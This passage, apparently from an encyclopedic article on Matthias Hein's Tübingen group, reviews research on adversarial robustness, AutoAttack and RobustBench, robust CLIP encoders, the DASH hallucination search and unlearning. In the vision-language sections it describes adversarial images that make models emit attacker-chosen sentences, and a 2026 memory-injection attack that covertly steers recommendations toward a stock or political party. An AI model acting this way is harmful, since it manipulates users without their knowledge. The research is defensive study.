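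Because the bell curves depend only on distance, Meinke and Hein could also prove a limit on the confidence across a ball of inputs, much as the 2017 robustness guarantee limits changes to a decision. They took 200 noise images and found, around each, the largest ball in which their method provably gives no class more than 1.1 times an equal share of the confidence. Then they attacked nine other methods inside those balls, counting an attack as successful when the confidence rose above the median for real images. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time against seven of the nine and 90.5 percent of the time against another.

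The ninth was ACET, trained here on real pictures instead of noise, and the attack never succeeded against it. On CIFAR-100, however, the attack succeeded 3.5 percent of the time. ACET therefore came close to the new method in practice, but without a proof. Meinke and Hein wrote that their method does not reduce accuracy, which is roughly true on CIFAR-10 (5.8 percent error against 5.6 for the standard network) but not on CIFAR-100 (25.9 against 23.3). The guarantee for noise also does not extend to unfamiliar photographs, which are a harder case. There the method did much better than a standard network, but slightly worse than an existing technique, outlier exposure, at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images.

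Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, offered a remedy that works on a network someone has already trained. Training normally settles on one value for each weight. A Bayesian treatment instead allows a range of plausible values, here in the shape of a bell curve, and averages the predictions. With two classes, this amounts approximately to replacing the network's score f(x) with

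z(x) = f(x) ÷ √(1 + (π/8) · v(x))

where v(x) is the variance that the uncertain weights give the score. Far out along a ray, f grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α², so z levels off. If f = α and v = α², for example, the ordinary confidence at α = 10 is already 0.99995, while the averaged confidence stays below 0.84 however large α becomes.

Treating only the last layer this way is enough, so the method takes little computation, and z always has the same sign as f, so the method does not reduce accuracy. The guarantee is weaker than Meinke and Hein's because the limit it puts on confidence, though below 1, can still be far above one half. Wider bell curves lower the limit but also lower the network's confidence on ordinary inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues proved the guarantee for two classes and had only experiments for more than two. The same three researchers published a follow-up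 in 2021, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*.

Since 2021, Hein has led the DFG project *Towards everywhere reliable classification*. In the project description, he calls it artificial to treat unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples as separate problems, as researchers usually do.

### AutoAttack

Overconfidence also causes trouble when researchers test adversarial robustness. In 2020, defences with provable guarantees could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes to an image were large. Most researchers therefore attacked their own models and reported robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this number too high.

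In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced much of the overstatement to the most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the image a step in the direction that raises the model's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed range of changes. The step size is fixed, and a poor choice makes the attack stall after a few steps, so running it for longer does little to strengthen the test. The usual loss also weakens the attack. When the model is almost certain of the right class, the slope of the loss is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions.

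The choice of loss made a large difference for a 2019 CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Its accuracy was 81.3 percent without an attack. An attack with the usual loss lowered this only to 79.7 percent, which would have made the model look almost invulnerable, but the same attack with a better loss lowered it to 41.2 percent.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

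- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size. It begins with large steps and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss or when progress has stopped, then continues from the best image so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a new loss, which divides the lead of the right class over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is 4/8, and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it the same. AutoAttack runs a version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
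- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, where the APGD attacks look for any error within the limit.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

Their diversity matters because any single attack can fail badly. A 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues had an accuracy of 79.3 percent on unaltered images. FAB did not lower it at all, while Square Attack cut it to 20.4 percent and the four attacks together cut it to 18.5 percent. The defence's own paper had reported 52.4 percent under attack.

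AutoAttack has no settings to adjust for each new defence. Earlier attacks did, so readers could not tell whether a high score meant a robust model or a poorly tuned attack. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published testing guidelines had sometimes tested their defences incorrectly. With fixed settings, anyone can rerun the test and compare results across papers. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

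They retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without a random component, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For the other, its result was within 0.03 percentage points of that from an attack that needed much more computation. The drop from the reported figure exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. All nine tests of defences that rely on randomness also gave lower figures than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

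The retest also changed which defences looked best. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang had reported 66.9 percent for one of their models, against 47.0 percent for the original adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, Wang and Zhang's model fell to 26.9 percent, while the Madry model fell only to 44.0. The most robust models all used some form of adversarial training.

AutoAttack's estimates are upper limits on a model's true robust accuracy. For one MNIST model, a proof showed that robust accuracy was at least 93.32 percent. AutoAttack's estimate was 93.96 percent, so it was too high by at most 0.64 percentage points.

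### RobustBench

The retest grew into a public ranking. *RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues at Tübingen and three other universities, introduced it with more than 120 evaluations. The site also lets people download many of the ranked models. To keep the test standardised, the maintainers accept only models that have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and reach their answer without running an optimisation. They set these rules because, they say, defences that break them often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

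RobustBench's best-known ranking tests networks on CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. In April 2026 the leader was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It classified 93.68 percent of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71 percent under attack. The best model in Croce and Hein's comparison had reached 59.5 percent under attack. None of the 98 models that Bunzel (2026) took from this ranking in *VanillaBench* is newer than 2024, so progress since then is harder to see.

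Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 98 models average 87.5 percent accuracy on these images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 percent. Part of that gap comes from the choice of network, since the robust models were only about 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary versions of the same or similar networks.

### Objections to the benchmark

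MeanSparse, the second-placed model on the 2026 list, shows how a fixed test can mislead. It adds an operation to the leading network after training. Its robust accuracy was 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, compared with the leader's 73.71, but an attack adapted to the added operation lowered the figure to 73.10, so the addition had brought no demonstrated gain. RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known figure and therefore puts MeanSparse second, while Bunzel, who used the AutoAttack figures, calls it the most robust model.

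Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that a proper evaluation needs an attack designed for the particular defence. RobustBench's maintainers agree in general, but answer that such attacks take a lot of time and are hard to compare, and that a standard test is accurate for most models that meet the benchmark's restrictions. They also invite outside researchers to submit better attacks, partly in case new defences overfit to AutoAttack.

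Those restrictions exclude defences that adjust the model or the input at the moment of use. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), including Hein, tested a representative selection of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None was significantly better than a fixed model, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect while also making it slower. This supports leaving such defences out of the ranking, but establishing it took careful case studies of the kind the critics had asked for. Croce and colleagues still considered the approach promising and published recommendations for testing it.

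Another objection is that the task is unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questioned the benchmark and singled out its CIFAR-10 ranking as the one researchers report most often. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and few real threats fit a limit on how much each pixel can change. A sticker on a road sign completely changes a small area, which the limit forbids, and bad weather changes the whole picture.

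In an example from the *RobustBench* documentation, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model got 74.4 percent right, and the three adversarially trained ones got 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 percent. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the various kinds of image corruption. RobustBench has separate rankings for such corruptions and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The group also developed attacks confined to a patch or a frame of the image. The maintainers defend the pixel limit mainly because it is useful elsewhere, for instance in making models easier to interpret and to adapt to new tasks. These benefits are a reason to study the limit, but they do not make it a realistic model of an attacker.

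### A grant for AI safety

Most of the funding for this work came from German public sources. The overconfidence paper, Meinke and Hein's paper and *RobustBench* all acknowledge funding from the research ministry through the Tübingen AI Center, from the machine learning Cluster of Excellence and from a further DFG grant. Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, also recommended a grant of 300,000 dollars over three years for Hein's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The grant was part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, which also awarded the university 590,000 dollars for robustness research by Wieland Brendel.

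## Vision-language and language models, 2022–2026

In 2022 and 2023 the group worked on visual counterfactual explanations, which alter an image until a classifier changes its decision, to show what the decision depends on. According to its news page, the group also found that the best ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on misleading cues, and released a dataset for measuring how much a model relies on them.

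Much of its work since then concerns vision-language models, which take an image together with text and reply in text.

### Robust CLIP

Many vision-language models process images with the image network from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The other network takes text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million captioned images so that the embeddings of an image and a matching text point in nearly the same direction. To classify a photograph, a user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose embedding is at the smallest angle to the photograph's. This works even for classes that nobody trained CLIP to recognise.

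LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open vision-language models, connect CLIP's pretrained image encoder to a language model and share the encoder's weaknesses. In 2023 Hein and Christian Schlarmann, a doctoral student in the group, showed that a change to an image too small to notice can make such a model output a sentence chosen by an attacker. An attacker could post such images online to send users to a fraudulent site.

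Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, repaired the encoder instead of the models built on it. They started from the original encoder φ₀ and trained a copy φ to minimise

L(x) = max over z within ε of x of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

For each training image, the original encoder produces a target embedding. A short attack then searches for an altered version of the image whose embedding under the new encoder is farthest from the target, and training moves that embedding back toward the target. The method, called FARE, needs no labels or captions because the targets come from the original encoder. Two passes over ImageNet were enough, requiring about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP.

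Because z can be the unaltered image, a small loss also means that the embeddings of ordinary images have hardly moved, so a language model trained with the old encoder can use the new one without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and any text's embedding changes by at most twice the distance the image's embedding has moved, divided by its length. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, for example, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 0.1.

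An earlier method, TeCoA, lacks this property. It trains the encoder to sort attacked images into ImageNet's classes, so the embeddings of anything outside those classes can change freely. It also controls only the direction of an embedding, while vision-language models use its length as well.

The table compares the encoders on image captioning and question answering with LLaVA, and on classification with CLIP alone, averaged over 13 datasets. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The number after each method's name is the size of change used in its training, in 255ths.

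| Test | Original CLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-2 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 115.5 | 88.3 | 109.9 | 102.4 |
| Captions, attacked | 3.1 | 35.3 | 31.0 | 40.9 |
| Questions | 74.5 | 63.2 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| Questions, attacked | 0.0 | 31.7 | 23.0 | 30.5 |
| Classification | 73.1 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
| Classification, attacked | 0.0 | 31.9 | 20.5 | 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on ordinary images. Under attack, FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 perform similarly except on captions. FARE-4's loss in classification accuracy varied widely between datasets. It slightly outperformed the original encoder on one collection of everyday objects, but accuracy fell from 77.9 to 63.8 percent on car models and from 62.6 to 18.3 percent on satellite images. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object is present in a picture.

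The clearest gain was against attacks meant to make the model produce a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences, including advice to sell one's stocks, on 25 images each. With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence in all 150 cases. With FARE-2 it did so in three, and with FARE-4 in none. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps because 500 steps were much less successful. FARE-4 withstood this one strong attack at both sizes of change tried, 2/255 and 4/255, but unlike Hein's 2017 result it comes with no guarantee, so the abstract's statement that such attacks "are no longer possible" goes too far.

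FARE also protects only the image encoder. The group worked with researchers elsewhere on the text encoder in *Robustness in Both Domains*, which the University of Tübingen lists as a NeurIPS 2025 paper. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), by another team, credits FARE with reducing TeCoA's overfitting but returns to guiding the training with text, using detailed descriptions.

### A better measure of similarity

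Adversarial training normally reduces accuracy on ordinary images, as it did here. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found a task on which it increases accuracy. The task uses the NIGHTS dataset, for which people chose which of two images was more like a reference image. A computer can make the same choice by comparing the angles between the images' embeddings.

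FARE training raised the share of cases in which a small CLIP encoder's output matched human judgments from 85.1 to 91.1 percent, and a larger encoder's from 81.7 to 87.2 percent. An attack on the reference image reduced agreement to zero for both original encoders, but only to 71.8 percent for the small FARE-trained encoder and 65.4 percent for the larger one. TeCoA did about as well as FARE on the small encoder and better on the larger one, so the improvement comes from adversarial training in general and not from FARE's particular loss.

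Croce and colleagues also reconstructed photographs from their embeddings, starting with a grey image and adjusting it until its embedding matched that of the photograph. This produced noise with the original encoder but a recognisable picture with the robust one. The result suggests that robust encoders agree better with people because their embeddings depend more on features people can see. One use of robust encoders is filtering out pornographic or violent images by comparing new pictures with known ones. When an attacker disguised unsafe images, the robust encoder's accuracy was 75 percent, while its competitors' fell below 40 percent.

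### Objects that are not there

Vision-language models also make mistakes on unaltered images. In the usual test, POPE, a model must say whether a photograph contains a given object, but the test covers only 80 kinds of object, and recent models answer nearly all its questions correctly. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) suspected that models were still making errors that POPE missed. They built an automatic search through ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures in which a model reports an absent object, such as a water cannon.

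1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead, without mentioning the object. Fireboats are an example.
2. An image generator draws each scene. An optimiser then adjusts the generator's input to minimise −log p − log(1 − d), where p is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it can see a water cannon, and d is a separate object detector's confidence that one is there.
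3. For each drawing, the search retrieves the 20 most similar real images and keeps those on which the model answers "yes" and the detector finds nothing.
4. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 more like it, applies the same filter and groups the results into clusters.

The last step separates systematic errors from accidents, since failures on dozens of similar pictures are not just chance. For comparison, Augustin and colleagues ran a version that skips the second step and searches with the written descriptions.

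For three models and 380 kinds of object, the two versions together found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. The version with drawings found more images for every model, and its images were stranger. PaliGemma, a Google model, wrongly detected leopards in photographs of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. A version of LLaVA wrongly detected dams in pictures of cartoon frogs.

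The method depends on the detector not missing objects, so Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each object by hand. The object was present in 5.2 percent of these images, and another 7.8 percent were ambiguous. The same check on PaliGemma's supposed errors in POPE found the object in 25.5 percent of them, so the test's labels were wrong in many of these cases.

Some of the errors carried over to models that had not been used in the search. On average, the images misled the largest version of Qwen2-VL, one of the best open models of the time, 18 percent of the time, and a version a tenth of its size 19 percent of the time. The wording of the question also affected PaliGemma, which answered "yes" on only 31 percent of the images the search had found for it when the question matched the one in its training data.

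For a new benchmark, DASH-B, two people selected 1,341 images that had led both Qwen2-VL and a Llama model to report an object that wasn't there, and added an equal number that do contain the object. GPT-4o-mini, the best model tested, answered 86.3 percent of the questions correctly. PaliGemma 2 correctly answered "no" on 97.3 percent of the images without the object in POPE, but on only 40.9 percent of those in DASH-B. Because DASH-B's images without the object were chosen for having fooled other models, these figures are not error rates for everyday use. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

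Training PaliGemma on images that DASH found raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4 to 68.0 percent, with small losses in captioning and on POPE. None of the training images were in the benchmark, but they came from the same search, so part of the gain may be specific to this kind of image.

### Making a language model forget

A developer may need to remove private data or dangerous knowledge from a language model, but training a new model without it costs too much. "Unlearning" methods adjust the finished model instead. They often only suppress the knowledge, which comes back when someone rephrases the question or trains the model further on something else.

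Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, proposed a method called JensUn. It trains the model on two goals at once. On questions about the unwanted facts, the model should answer "No idea". On other questions, its probabilities for each next word should stay as they were. For both goals the method measures the remaining error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

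where P and Q are the desired and actual probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more usual measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The choice between the KL divergence and JSD matters most at the start of training. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next word of "No idea". The gradient that pushes the model towards that word has size 2(1 − q) with the KL divergence and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) with JSD. If q is 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. The gradient for the second goal is zero at first, because the model has not changed yet. With KL, training therefore starts with a large gradient towards "No idea" and none for the second goal, and in the experiments the quality of the model's answers never recovered. With JSD, both gradients start small and grow together.

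To test whether a model had forgotten facts, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions on five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and 500 related questions that the model should still answer correctly. They asked each question in 15 wordings, both alone and after other questions, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. Before unlearning, a Llama model with three billion parameters gave at least one correct answer for 76 percent of the facts. JensUn reduced that share to zero, while accuracy on the related questions fell from 60.1 to 56.0 percent.

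The next table shows how much unlearned knowledge came back after further training on unrelated material or on the related questions. The win rate compares the quality of general answers with the original model's, and 0.5 means no difference. GradDiff trains the model away from the unwanted answers, and RMU alters its internal representations.

| Method and training steps | Win rate | Facts recalled (%) | After unrelated training (%) | After related training (%) |
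|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 400 | 0.15 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL divergence, 400 | 0.38 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU, 400 | 0.36 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn, 200 | 0.48 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 | 0.53 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The durability claimed in the paper's title thus depends on the longer training. After the default 200 steps, related questions brought back as much forgotten knowledge as they did with RMU. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on the forgotten facts for two of the five topics. It then recalled 5 percent of the facts on the other three topics after 200 steps and 15 percent after 1,000.

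Forgetting whole subjects did more damage to the model's other knowledge. When JensUn removed ten famous people from another small model, recall in question answering fell from 78.6 to 6.1 percent, but accuracy on questions the model was still meant to answer fell from 60.8 to 42.4 percent. With 20 people, recall after unlearning was 16.9 percent. Singh and colleagues did not test models above eight billion parameters or conversations in which someone works towards the forgotten fact over several questions.

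### Work in 2026

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, a February 2026 preprint by Schlarmann and Hein, describes manipulated images that let a vision-language model behave normally in a long conversation until a chosen topic comes up, then make it recommend what the attacker wants, such as a stock or a political party. An attack counts as successful only if the earlier answers contain no trace of the recommendation, so the user has no warning. The experiments used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and changed each colour value by up to 8/255, twice the largest change covered by FARE's training.

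In July, Amit Peleg and colleagues in the group returned to unlearning with *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, which treats it as an asymmetric generalization problem. The experiment with famous people had met the same difficulty. The University of Tübingen list also includes a paper by Dominik Seip and Hein on attacking AI agents that operate a computer, accepted at the language-modelling conference COLM.

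Hein also has a project with Jonas Geiping to find out how and why AI systems become less safe when they run for a long time. Geiping leads a research group on safety and efficiency at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The two had already worked together on how to compare attempts to get round language models' safeguards. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, funds the project under its programme "Science of Trustworthy AI". The funder's project page lists no funding amount or results.

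The Carl Zeiss Foundation also funded DASH and the unlearning work, through a project on safe machine learning in healthcare. Singh and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy as well, which had supported Hein's earlier robustness research.

### A definition of AGI

In October 2025 Hein co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, whose first author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it gives each AI system a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 is AGI, based on a list of human abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory in psychology.

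*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) cites a paper with 33 authors, of whom Hein is listed 21st. His co-authorship is fair evidence that he thinks AGI can be defined and measured against human abilities, but not of when he expects it or how dangerous he thinks it would be. His co-authors include Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models, so the group clearly did not need to agree on a forecast.

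### Former members

Several people who worked on robustness with Hein now work on the safety or reliability of AI elsewhere. David Stutz, whom Hein and Bernt Schiele supervised jointly, left in 2022 and is at Google DeepMind, according to the group's staff page. Alexander Meinke, who had proved limits on networks' confidence far from their training data, left in 2023 for Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

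Francesco Croce, the first author of AutoAttack, also left in 2023. Croce's thesis won the university's prize for the best doctorate in computer science and a dissertation award from the German pattern recognition society. Croce is now an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland, and still publishes with the group. Maximilian Augustin, who worked on DASH, joined the French AI company Mistral in 2025.

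Maksym Andriushchenko was a master's student under Hein and co-wrote the 2017 robustness guarantee and the overconfidence paper. After a doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne, Andriushchenko returned to Tübingen to lead the AI Safety and Alignment group at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Andriushchenko also led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the summer of 2026, Andriushchenko, Geiping and Sahar Abdelnabi taught a new course on AI safety at the university.
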